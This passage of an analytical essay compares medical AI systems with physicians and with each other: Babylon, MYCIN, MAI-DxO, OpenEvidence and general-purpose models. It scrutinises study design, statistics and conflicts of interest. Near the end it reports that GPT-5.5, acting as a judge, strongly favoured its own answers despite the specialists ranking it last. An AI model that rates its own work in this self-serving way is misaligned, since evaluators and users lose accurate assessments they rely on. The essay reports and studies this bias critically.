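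Babylon also published a study comparing its system with seven doctors on written cases. By the company's figures, the system's triage advice was safe 97% of the time, against 93% for the doctors. In *The Lancet* later that year, Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong pointed out that doctors, not patients, had entered the symptoms, that Babylon had not tested for statistical significance, and that one doctor's poor performance had skewed the comparison. In a group of seven, one doctor who scored 20 points below the rest would lower the average by about 3 points, most of the 4-point gap in safety. Fraser and colleagues concluded that the study offered no convincing evidence that Babylon's system could outperform doctors in any realistic situation, and that the system might do significantly worse.

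David Watkins, a cancer specialist who at first posted anonymously as "Dr Murphy", had meanwhile been publishing examples of the chatbot's triage advice. In one, he entered the same chest pain and other details for a man and a woman. The chatbot raised the possibility of a heart attack for the man, but suggested a panic attack or depression for the woman. Heart attacks are less common in women of that age, which might explain part of the difference, but even a modest chance of one is reason enough to send someone to hospital.

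Babylon replied in 2020 that Watkins had run about 2,400 tests and that its own clinicians had found genuine errors in only 20 of them. These figures don't measure how often ordinary patients received bad advice, because Watkins was looking for failures and Babylon was judging its own product. Britain's medical device regulator later told Watkins it shared his concerns.

Babylon went public in 2021 at a valuation of about $4 billion and collapsed in August 2023. eMed bought its British business out of administration. Babylon had lost large sums, especially on its American contracts to manage patients' care, so its collapse is not evidence about its chatbot's accuracy.

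### Who ran the tests and who followed the patients

| System | Who chose the test cases | Who published the results | Did anyone follow patients' outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Dombal's program | Nobody; the team took nearly all suitable admissions | Its developers, later with other hospitals | Yes, in the 1986 study |
| MYCIN | A physician who did not know its rules for meningitis | Its developers | No |
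| Watson for Oncology | Hospitals, from their own patients | The hospitals, sometimes with IBM staff | Not in the concordance studies |
| Babylon | Largely the company | The company | Not in the 2018 tests |

The developers or sellers of all four systems, including the two academic ones, helped produce the published results. Liu and colleagues estimated how much this can matter for abdominal-pain tools, using the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines how well a tool detects a disease with how well it rules it out. The ratio was about three times as high when developers tested their own tool as when independent investigators tested it. For a tool that correctly classifies 80% of sick people and 80% of healthy people, tripling the ratio would raise both figures to about 87%. The ratio was about eight times as high when a tool was tested where it was built rather than at an independent centre,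 a difference that would raise both figures from 80% to 92%.

These comparisons are between different studies, so they don't prove that developers exaggerated. A tool may really work better for patients like those whose records were used to build it, and for the developers' colleagues, who know how to use it. Either way, a hospital that buys such a tool should expect worse results than the developers reported.

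The only evidence on patient outcomes comes from computer-aided diagnosis of abdominal pain. Adams and colleagues followed patients until they left hospital or died. The share of inflamed appendixes that had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% before the project to 11.5% during it, and surgeons performed fewer needless operations. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, a change that chance could easily explain. Because the comparison was with an earlier period, other changes in the hospitals may have contributed. The forms and feedback may also have made doctors more careful, regardless of the computer's advice.

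Liu and colleagues found only one controlled trial of how decision tools affected patients, and it included 5,193 people. Doctors who had a tool admitted 34–39% of patients to hospital, against 42.8% for doctors without one, but the trial found no clear difference in burst appendixes or needless operations. The trial's size and its control group's admission rate almost exactly match the figures that Adams and colleagues give for Whipps Cross in London, one of their eight hospitals, where 42.8% of patients were admitted before the computers arrived. The two studies therefore probably describe some of the same patients. If so, the control group may consist of patients seen before the computers arrived, which would mean that patients were not randomly assigned to doctors with or without a computer.

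## Language models against physicians on written cases and emergency records

De Dombal's program could only diagnose the causes of abdominal pain and MYCIN could only advise on infections, but a general-purpose model can attempt any case that someone can put into words. Brodeur and colleagues made one of the broadest comparisons with physicians, in six experiments with o1-preview and its successor o1, both released by OpenAI in late 2024. Their preprint reported superhuman performance in every experiment. It also had the word "superhuman" in its title, but the title no longer included the word when *Science* published the study in April 2026.

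The preprint's own figures don't support "every experiment". One of the six experiments included no physicians, and in two others the model did not clearly outperform the physicians.

### Published cases and memorised answers

The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes a series of difficult cases in which a physician reasons through a patient's record before learning the diagnosis. Researchers have tested diagnostic programs on these cases since the 1950s. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview 143 of them, published from 2021 to September 2024, and two physicians scored its lists of possible diagnoses. In the preprint, the correct diagnosis was on the list in 78.3% of cases and first in 52%. On 70 of the cases, o1-preview named the correct diagnosis or something very close 88.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for the older GPT-4. No physicians attempted the cases, so this experiment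 shows that models had improved but not whether they outperformed physicians.

The journal had published most of these cases before the model's training data ended in October 2023. Brodeur and colleagues checked for memorised answers and found no significant difference between the model's accuracy on cases from before that date (79.8%) and after it (73.5%). But those percentages imply that only 34 of the 143 cases came after it, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, from about 10 points in favour of the later cases to 23 points in favour of the earlier ones. The model could therefore have benefited substantially from memorised answers without the check detecting it. Its accuracy on the later cases is more reassuring than the comparison, because it solved 25 of 34 cases whose answers were published too recently to be in its training data.

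Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, thinks that only a prospective study, in which the model gives its answer before anyone knows the correct one, can remove the doubt (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*). Unpublished cases are another safeguard, and Brodeur and colleagues also used some of these.

### Reasoning scores and treatment plans

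The model scored far higher than physicians on R-IDEA, a measure of how well they write up their reasoning. On 20 teaching cases, each split into four stages, it earned a perfect score for 78 of its 80 answers. In an earlier study, attending physicians, who have finished their training, had earned 28 perfect scores and residents 16. At the outset of each case, the model listed a median of 92% of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the most dangerous possibilities. This was not significantly more than the physicians listed, but the comparison covered only 18 cases, too few to rule out an advantage.

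Two further experiments reused cases from randomised trials of GPT-4 as an aid to physicians. Five were management cases, which asked what to do next for a patient. The other six were diagnostic cases from a landmark 1994 study of computer programs. The preprint gives these median scores:

| | Management cases | Landmark diagnostic cases |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 86% | 97% |
| GPT-4 alone | 42% | 92% |
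| Physicians with GPT-4 | 41% | 76% |
| Physicians with conventional resources | 34% | 74% |

"Conventional resources" included UpToDate and internet searches, so these physicians were not working from memory.

On the management cases, o1-preview scored an estimated 49 points higher than physicians with conventional resources, with a confidence interval of 32 to 66. This is the study's strongest result on treatment and is evidence against the idea that models can diagnose but not plan, though how much it proves depends on the scoring. Twenty-five physicians had helped develop the cases and agree on what deserved credit. According to *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, the trial that supplied the physicians' scores, graders gave credit for good answers but did not deduct points for bad ones. A response that advised the woman with diabetes to consider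 both one injection a day and four could therefore have earned the points for the right plan without losing any for the wrong one.

Such a rubric favours long answers. In the trial, each extra 100 characters was associated with about 0.3 more points. At that rate, an answer would need about 16,000 more characters, or 2,500 words, to gain 49 points, so length probably explains only part of the lead. More generous grading of the newer answers could explain another part, since the physicians' scores came from the earlier trial. Mixing the old and new answers and grading them blind would have prevented this difference in grading.

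### Why GPT-4 beat the physicians who were using it

The landmark cases protect best against memorised answers because they have never been public. Oddly, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 16 points lower on these cases than GPT-4 alone.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 50 physicians, about half of them residents. Half of the group were randomly assigned to use GPT-4 along with their usual resources. Everyone had an hour for up to six cases. For each case they wrote down three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final choice and up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. Physicians with GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher than those without it (confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without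 it (2 to 30).

Goh and colleagues suggest that the wording of the prompts made the difference. The investigators had refined their own prompt over several attempts and gave the model each full case with all the questions. The physicians had no training in prompting, and 29 of the 50 had used a language model less than once a month or never. Physicians who had used language models more appeared to gain 5 points more from the model, but the estimate was too imprecise to rely on. The physicians could consult the model however they chose, so some may have asked it a narrow question and kept to their own idea.

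The scoring may also account for some of the gap. The final diagnosis earned at most two points, while the three next steps could earn six, and the findings for and against each diagnosis earned more. A model fills in every box in seconds, while a physician with ten minutes per case may leave some blank after finding the right answer. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the accuracy of the physicians' final diagnoses either, but this doesn't show how far GPT-4 alone would have beaten them on that measure.

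In the management trial, by contrast, physicians with GPT-4 scored about the same as GPT-4 alone. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that doctors may be deferring to the model without realising it. That is possible, but equal averages are weak evidence for it. Physicians who ignored half of the model's good suggestions and substituted equally good ideas of their own would have scored the same. If deference were a general habit, physicians in the diagnostic trial should have scored much closer to GPT-4's 92%.

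Brodeur and colleagues' comparison on the landmark cases was inconclusive. They estimated that o1-preview scored 20 points higher than physicians with conventional resources, but the confidence interval ran from just below zero to 41. With only six cases, the estimate would be imprecise however many physicians answered them.

### Estimating probabilities

The test of probabilities compared answers with reference ranges worked out from the medical literature, so it did not depend on experts' opinion of a good answer. The ranges came from an earlier study in which 553 clinicians estimated the chance of a disease before and after a test result. Brodeur and colleagues put the same questions to o1-preview 100 times each.

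After a positive stress test for heart disease, the reference chance of disease was 2–11%. The model's median estimate was 10.9%, while the clinicians' was 70%. The clinicians and GPT-4, which estimated 69%, made much the same mistake about base rates that MetaMed's founder complained of. The newer model was also far closer than the clinicians on breast cancer. But after a positive test for pneumonia, the model and the clinicians both estimated about 95%, when the reference range was 46–65%. After a positive test for a urinary tract infection, the chance was at most 8.3%, but the clinicians estimated 80% and the model 90%.

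The model was right about the heart and wrong about the bladder, which fits the earlier research on case specificity. The questions were simple and had known answers, so they could have shown that the model was better in every area, but they did not.

### Second opinions on emergency patients

For the last experiment, Brodeur and colleagues used real patient records that had not been edited for teaching. They randomly selected 80 patients admitted through the emergency room of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston during a two-week period, but could not retrieve the data for one. The model o1 and two internal medicine specialists each read each record as it stood at three points, and listed up to five possible diagnoses each time.

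Two other physicians had read each patient's whole record, including later visits, to settle the final diagnosis. The same two then scored the lists. To hide who had written what, the investigators used software to put every list into the same format and spell out abbreviations. The preprint reports how often each adviser's list contained the right diagnosis or something very close:

| Point of care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
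|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Seen by the emergency physician | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The version in *Science* covers 76 patients instead of 79. In that version, the model scored 67.1% at triage and the two physicians scored 55.3% and 50.0%, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

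The blinding worked for most lists, since both raters answered "can't tell" about five times out of six. One rater identified the source correctly for 14.8% of lists and the other for 2.7%. If these are shares of all the lists, the first rater was right on about nine guesses in ten and the second on fewer than two in ten. Both results are far from chance, so the second rater had apparently noticed a difference between the human and AI lists but misjudged which was which. Raters' expectations could therefore have influenced some scores, though probably not enough of them to explain the whole lead at triage.

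Chance is a bigger worry. The preprint's 65.8% and 54.4% at triage are 52 and 43 correct out of 79, a lead of nine patients, or 11.4 percentage points. If the model and the physician had read the records of two separate groups of 79 patients, the standard error of that difference would be

√(0.658 × 0.342/79 + 0.544 × 0.456/79) ≈ 0.077

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −4 to 27 points, so the model could be anywhere from slightly worse than the physician to far better. The published scores, 51 out of 76 for the model and 42 for the physician, give almost the same interval. Against the other physician, who got 38 right, the model's published lead is 17 points, with an interval of about 2 to 33.

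The model and the physicians read the same records, so a paired analysis can compare their answers patient by patient. As in the Watson studies, only the patients on whom one adviser was right and the other wrong can show which is better. Suppose the model alone was right on *b* patients and the physician alone on *c*. The totals tell us that *b* − *c* = 9, but not the number of disagreements, *b* + *c*. If the model was right on every patient the physician was right on, and on nine more, the disagreements split 9 to 0. Two equally good advisers would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.4% of the time. For a split of 21 to 12, the probability is about 16%.

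The lead is statistically significant only if the two disagreed on 17 patients or fewer. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 38. Their mistakes are probably related, because some patients are harder to diagnose than others, but the preprint gives only the total scores. Readers could check whether the lead is significant if they knew how many patients each one alone diagnosed correctly.

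Including more patients would narrow the interval but would not make two physicians representative of the profession. Both were internists reading notes about people they had never met, so it is inaccurate to describe the result as AI beating emergency doctors. The later notes also contained the treating doctors' own assessments, so by the time of admission, part of the task was to recognise a conclusion that another physician had already written down.

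### Paying for each test

Unlike these experiments, in which somebody else had collected the facts, a study at Microsoft made the adviser collect them. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 of the *New England Journal*'s cases into a kind of game that starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The player can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the game.

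A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and releases a finding only when the player asks for it specifically. If the player orders a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper generates a plausible result, because answering "not available" would reveal that the player was on the wrong track. Each round of questions counts as a $300 visit, and each test costs what one large American health system charged for it in 2023. An LLM judge then compares the player's diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if any difference would leave the patient's treatment largely unchanged.

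Microsoft's MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one general-purpose model act as a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, and another picks the tests that would best distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to wasteful spending, and a fifth checks the others' work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 stuck to antibiotic poisoning as the explanation, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and gave the wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. MAI-DxO started with a question about hand sanitiser and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

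| Player | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 generalist physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The row for o3 alone is the most informative for the claim about general-purpose models. With a few lines of instructions and no medical adaptation, o3 came within 7 points of the best score. The panel mainly saved money. It was significantly more accurate than o3 alone only when several panels worked on the same case.

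Language models ran the game and marked the diagnoses, which is a reason to doubt the scores, particularly as the judge was also o3. But physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and found eight doubtful ones, none of which gave away the diagnosis. Other physicians re-marked 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the judge on five, four of which it had marked too strictly. The physicians who played the game saw only the 56 newest cases, while the AI scores cover all 304, but the AI players tended to do better on those 56. Most of the 56 were also published after the models' training data ended, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the result.

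The main objection is that the study compared a model trained on text about every branch of medicine with generalists working alone from memory. Nori and colleagues told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or any other online source, because the answers are easy to find online. The physicians could not consult colleagues either. Seventeen of the 21 were primary care physicians and four were hospital generalists, and they spent about 12 minutes on each case. In practice, a family doctor would refer such a patient to a specialist.

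Microsoft answered part of this objection in the version that *Science* published in October 2026. According to Park (2026), in iNews24's Korean news report *의사보다 낫네*, physicians with textbooks and internet searches were right in 36% of cases, those without were right in 22%, and MAI-DxO scored 83%. The ban on references therefore accounted for 14 points, less than a quarter, of the 61-point gap between MAI-DxO and physicians without references. On a separate set of records from patients admitted through an American emergency department, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

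Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) pointed out that the comparison still left out specialists and teams. Adding them would expose a limit in the benchmark. The reference diagnosis for each case is the one the journal published, which the patient's own doctors had usually reached in the end. By that standard, a hospital's specialists would score close to 100% if they had enough time and tests. The benchmark can show that a model is much better than one generalist with a browser, but it leaves a model almost no room to beat a good hospital except on speed or cost.

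Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the study could not measure false alarms. An adviser that suspects a rare disease in every patient would do well on these cases but would harm patients in a family practice by raising false alarms.

### Newer models

OpenAI has replaced o1 and o3 several times. The best of the latest MAI-DxO results came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's report (Sizov, 2026). Much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and the panel added some more. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 too, so the published scores probably understate how well the models patients can now consult would perform.

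They may not understate it by much on these cases. The 83% reported in 2026 is no higher than the 85.5% that the most expensive setting reached with o3 in 2025. The two versions may differ in their settings and scoring, so this doesn't prove that progress has stopped. More likely, the cases have become too easy to separate good models from better ones. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London told the Science Media Centre that he thinks models have saturated benchmarks of this kind. We can't tell from the scores whether a model's improvement from 83% to 88% on published puzzles would matter a little or a great deal to patients.

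### How far a diagnosis stands in for care

Some of the evidence from 2026 is less favourable to the models. According to a summary by M3 Global Research, A. Rao and colleagues concluded in *JAMA Network Open* that language models were not yet ready to make clinical decisions by themselves, because they tended to settle on a diagnosis too early when several were still possible. The hand sanitiser case is an example of this error.

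This is compatible with the emergency-room experiment, where the model's lead was largest when information was scarcest, because that experiment gave full credit for any list of five diagnoses that included the right one. On the *New England Journal* cases, o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis 78% of the time but put it first only 52% of the time. A model can be good at thinking of possibilities and still commit to the wrong one too soon. A physician checking for something she may have overlooked mostly needs the list, but the woman with diabetes has nobody to sort through it for her, so she depends much more on the first answer.

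All the advisers in these tests worked only from text. Adam Rodman, a senior investigator on Brodeur and colleagues' study, told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that when he examines a patient he can hear hesitation in their voice, and that he can telephone other people for information. He said models are good at combining information that a physician has already selected, or at collecting it from a patient in conversation, but not at the rest of this work. The physicians in the experiments could not do that work either, which made the comparison fair but excluded the tasks at which a physician's advantage is probably greatest, such as noticing the arthritic hands of the woman with diabetes.

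A correct diagnosis helps only if it changes what happens next, and the emergency-room figures give some idea of how often the model's diagnoses might do so. At triage, the model was correct for 52 of the 79 patients and the better physician for 43. By admission, with more test results and notes to read, the model was correct for 63 and the physician for 60, so the model's lead had shrunk from nine patients to three. For most of those nine, then, the model's advice would probably have sped up a diagnosis that the physician later made anyway.

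The study did not record whether the nine patients had conditions such as sepsis, where a few hours can decide whether someone lives, or slow-growing tumours, where a few hours make no difference. It also did not record whether the treating doctors already suspected the right disease. Rodman sees the model as a second pair of eyes, and thinks its most obvious use is to catch doctors' errors before they happen. Trials in working hospitals are needed to find out whether that helps patients, and Microsoft has begun a study of MAI-DxO at the same Boston hospital.

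## General-purpose models against specialised medical AI: the OpenEvidence dispute

In Microsoft's diagnosis experiments, a general-purpose model not adapted to medicine came within a few points of the elaborate panel Microsoft had built on top of it. Yet companies that sell specialised medical tools promise that adapting a model to medicine gives doctors better answers. The best known of these tools is OpenEvidence, a free search service for doctors that answers questions using medical journals and makes its money from advertising. Investors valued the company at $12 billion in January 2026, according to *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence, OpenAI* (Lazarus, 2026).

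In June 2026 two studies compared OpenEvidence with leading general-purpose models on real questions from doctors and reached opposite conclusions. Neither study had doctors answer the questions, so neither shows whether a model can outperform a doctor.

### How retrieval works, and how it can make answers worse

OpenEvidence and most of its competitors use retrieval-augmented generation. When a doctor asks a question, software searches a collection of articles and guidelines, picks the passages that seem closest to the question, and adds them to the text a language model reads before writing the answer. The model can then draw on trials published after its training ended, and the doctor can look up the references. OpenEvidence's references seem to exist. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, analysed 4,979 of them and confirmed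 none as fabricated, though they did not test whether the articles supported OpenEvidence's claims.

Retrieval can also do harm if the search returns the wrong references. Eric Oermann, the senior investigator on one of the June studies, makes this point in a STAT News report by Palmer (2026), *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* Suppose the record of the woman with diabetes wrongly says she has type 2, and her physician asks how to start insulin for it. The search will probably return sound guidelines on type 2, and the model will write well-referenced advice for the wrong type of diabetes.

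Retrieval helps overall only if the search finds the right passages often enough. Suppose a model answers 85% of questions correctly from memory, 95% with the right passages and 60% with misleading ones. Retrieval then raises its accuracy only if the search succeeds more than about 71% of the time, since 0.95 × 0.71 + 0.60 × 0.29 is roughly 0.85. If a newer model got 92% right from memory, the search would have to succeed more than about 91% of the time, or less often if the newer model was also better at ignoring misleading passages.

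Both June studies compared a tool that searches medical sources with general-purpose models that could search the whole web. They don't show how either would do without searching.

### The study in *Nature Medicine*

The first of the two studies came from NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (December 2025), Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues reported that three general-purpose models outscored OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI on 1,000 questions. *Nature Medicine* published an expanded version with newer models on 12 June 2026.

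Half of the 1,000 questions came from MedQA, a public set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. The other half came from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, and an LLM judge uses it to grade a model's reply. The expanded version added 100 real queries from clinicians. The MedQA and HealthBench scores below are from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, and those for the real queries are from Vishwanath and colleagues' *Peer Review File* (2026), which the journal released with the article.

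| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real queries (mean, 1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77 | 3.52 |
| Google's AI search summaries | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

On MedQA, Claude's lead over OpenEvidence is three questions out of 500. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 4 percentage points. Gemini's lead of 7.8 points has an interval of about 5 to 11, so chance does not explain it. Memorised answers might, because the questions and answers are public. OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, says his company chose not to train on them. But as Kucharski points out in *Benchmark bickering*, the company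 had itself announced the summer before that its AI was the first to score 100% on the US licensing examination.

A different objection applies to HealthBench: OpenAI made the benchmark, the winning model and, in the original version of the study, the only judge, GPT-4.1. One of the journal's reviewers called this "epistemic circularity". OpenEvidence complained that on one question it scored 20% worse for leaving out a particular email header.

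The reviewers also objected that, for the original version, the researchers had typed questions into the medical tools' websites but sent them to the general-purpose models through an API, a connection that lets one program query another directly. A website may add hidden instructions or cut answers short. The reviewers also criticised the researchers for drawing conclusions about two categories of AI from two medical tools and three general-purpose models, and for not checking for harmful advice.

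Vishwanath and colleagues responded by dropping the comparisons between categories and replacing GPT-4.1 with three judges from different companies. They kept using the medical tools' websites because the tools offered them no API. They added the 100 real queries, which clinicians had put to the hospital's own secure version of GPT. Three physicians from a group of 12 rated each answer for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written it. All 12 ranked the general-purpose models above the medical tools. The raters did not flag any system's answers as harmful or invented significantly more often than the others'.

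One reviewer wanted these ratings to be the main evidence, with HealthBench as a supplement, and remarked, "We are being played by the tech companies." Vishwanath and colleagues agreed that the ratings should be the main evidence. The queries had never been public, so memorised answers can't explain the result.

OpenEvidence's most obvious weakness was presentation. It averaged only 2.84 for clarity, and in optional notes on poor answers, raters flagged disorganised writing 13 times, compared with at most three times for any other system. Its four factual errors were close to the three each for GPT-5.2 and Claude. But if the overall score is a simple average of the four ratings, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three, which is below every general-purpose model's overall score. Raters also listed 12 omissions that mattered for safety, compared with two to four for each general-purpose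 model.

UpToDate's result is harder to interpret because the tool refused to answer 19% of the queries, while OpenEvidence and the general-purpose models refused 1–3%. If raters gave every refusal the minimum score of 1, UpToDate's actual answers must have averaged about 3.68, as good as Gemini's. In their notes, raters listed about as many problems with UpToDate's answers as with GPT-5.2's, which fits this reading. A tool that declines to answer when it finds no good source may be less useful than its rivals but no less accurate.

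### The study with OpenEvidence's own questions

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) started with 3,600 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June. A language model lightly reworded them to remove identifying details. OpenEvidence then emailed 12,000 American physicians, and 149 completed the survey. They covered 620 of the questions, in 30 specialties, and each physician received questions from their own specialty.

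For each question, the physician compared answers from two systems chosen at random from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, and judged which was better on five dimensions. Both answers appeared in the same format, without the systems' names. About two-thirds of the physicians saw only the text, and the rest also saw the citations. The main analysis used the ratings from physicians who saw only the text.

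Feng and colleagues' measure is the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. OpenEvidence beat GPT-5.5 on accuracy in 45.0% of their comparisons and lost in 14.7%, a win difference of about 30 points, and the rest were ties. Averaged over each system's three opponents, the win differences were as follows, with 95% confidence intervals:

| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
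|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 24.7 (18.4 to 30.8) | 29.6 (21.5 to 37.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 (−9.3 to 6.3) | −13.7 (−23.9 to −3.5) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 (−9.5 to 5.3) | 3.5 (−7.0 to 14.1) |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 (−29.1 to −13.3) | −19.4 (−30.8 to −8.5) |

OpenEvidence also led on completeness, ease of checking and quality of sources. Many of its wins were narrow. Its win difference on accuracy was 9.6 points, counting only the answers that physicians called "much better".

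Some of these ratings may reflect the physicians' general impression of an answer. OpenEvidence's largest lead, 38.8 points, was for the quality of its sources, although the physicians in the main analysis could not see its citations. They may have judged the sources by the trials and guidelines mentioned in the text, or rated them highly because they already liked the answer. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was 35.7 points among physicians who saw citations, compared with 24.7 among those who did not. Displaying a reference does not make a statement more accurate, so either the difference is due to chance or the references made the answers more persuasive.

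### What could have reversed the result

| | Vishwanath and colleagues' real queries | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the questions | Clinicians using a hospital's version of GPT | Doctors using OpenEvidence |
| Questions | 100 | 620 |
| Raters | 12 physicians, with no known matching to topics | 149 physicians, matched by specialty |
| Rating | Each answer separately, from 1 to 4 | Two answers side by side |
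| Format and length | Each system's own | One format for all, lengths unchanged |
| Route to OpenEvidence | Its website | Its API |
| Agreement between raters (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.10–0.20 | 0.09–0.38 |
| Who recruited and paid the raters in the second study | – | OpenEvidence |

Raters agreed poorly in both studies, but random disagreement mostly makes differences between systems harder to detect. It would not put OpenEvidence consistently behind in one study and consistently ahead in the other. The rating scale is also unlikely to explain the opposite results. Side-by-side comparison can turn a small, consistent advantage into a large difference in wins, but it should not change which system has the advantage.

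Answer length affected the results but did not decide the winner. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. This probably explains much of its poor showing, because it roughly broke even on accuracy when its answer was longer. OpenEvidence won on accuracy by 17.2 points even when its answer was shorter. Physicians without an OpenEvidence account also preferred it, by 22.6 points compared with 33.8 among those who had one, so familiarity with the product doesn't explain its lead either.

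Newer general-purpose models can't explain the difference between the two studies, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested in both and went from well ahead of OpenEvidence to behind it. OpenEvidence may have improved between February, when the NYU researchers collected its answers to the real queries, and June. Collecting answers by hand rather than through the API may also have mattered. When Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested medical products both ways for a safety benchmark in *First, do NOHARM*, answers collected by hand scored lower than answers from the API in every case they could compare. They collected the two sets on different dates, so updates to the products could also explain the lower scores.

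The most obvious possible explanation for the difference is where the questions came from. A company naturally tunes its product to the questions its users ask, and doctors may take different problems to a chatbot than to a search tool. The decision tools for abdominal pain likewise did much better in studies done where they were built. Oermann told Palmer that NYU's doctors asked short questions, while the questions in the other study were far longer. That difference in length is doubtful, because the 20 randomly chosen examples that Feng and colleagues print are all single sentences.

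Both studies used HealthBench, so it offers a partial check. When LLM judges applied the rubrics, OpenEvidence trailed every general-purpose model by at least 14 points. When Feng and colleagues had physicians compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence came first, with a win difference on accuracy of 14.1 points (3.3 to 25.3). The use of questions from OpenEvidence's own users therefore can't explain the whole reversal, though it may explain part of it. OpenEvidence's lead was larger on those questions, but the two intervals overlap.

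The remaining possible explanations are the raters and the presentation of the answers. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi says that an overall ranking favours the general-purpose models because they are more fluent and conversational. A physician from another field may reward a clear answer and miss an outdated dose that a specialist would notice. The second study also used a common format, which may have made OpenEvidence's answers easier to read. To separate these explanations, investigators could put both sets of real questions to every system by the same route on the same day, and have specialists and non-specialists rate the same answers.

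### Conflicts of interest

OpenEvidence accused the NYU researchers of "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest". The company said that they had asked for access to its API to power a competing product at their hospital, that it had declined, and that the paper then "coincidentally appeared". It demanded a retraction and a public apology in a letter to *Nature Medicine*'s editors. Oermann replied that he and his colleagues stood by their results and had disclosed the relevant interests as their institution and the journal required.

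The researchers submitted the study on 1 December 2025, so the refusal could have prompted it only if it came before then. They may well have had an interest in the result, since they recommend that hospitals develop their own models, according to TechTarget. But the physicians who rated the real queries did not know which answers were OpenEvidence's. The publisher of UpToDate made a more useful criticism, calling the sample limited and impossible to reproduce. The researchers released the rating scale and sample questions but not the full set, so outsiders can't check how they chose the 100 queries.

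Three days after the *Nature Medicine* article appeared, OpenEvidence asked another group of researchers to run a new comparison, and they posted their results less than two weeks later. The company helped plan the data collection for this second study, supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the researchers had ties to OpenEvidence. They fixed the analysis in advance, and the statistician did not know which system was which. They also published every question, answer and rating, which makes this study much easier to check than the first.

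These safeguards protect the analysis but not the choices made before it. OpenEvidence decided when to propose a comparison, and the test used questions from its own users. Only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed the survey, and those willing to rate AI answers for OpenEvidence may not be typical. A company that expects to lose can also choose not to propose a study, so published company-sponsored comparisons will tend to favour the sponsors even if each is conducted honestly.

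### Language models as judges

Feng and colleagues also had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same pairs of answers as the specialist physicians, again without being told which system wrote each one. The models generally agreed with the specialists that OpenEvidence was best but ranked the others differently. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical usefulness, although the specialists had ranked it last.

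Feng and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Four systems form six pairs, and tau is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by six. Averaged over the five dimensions, agreement with the specialists was 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude and −0.2 for GPT-5.5. This means Gemini ordered about 4.4 of the six pairs as the specialists did, and GPT-5.5 about 2.4, fewer than the three expected from guessing. A jury combining the models averaged −0.067, worse than Gemini or Claude alone.

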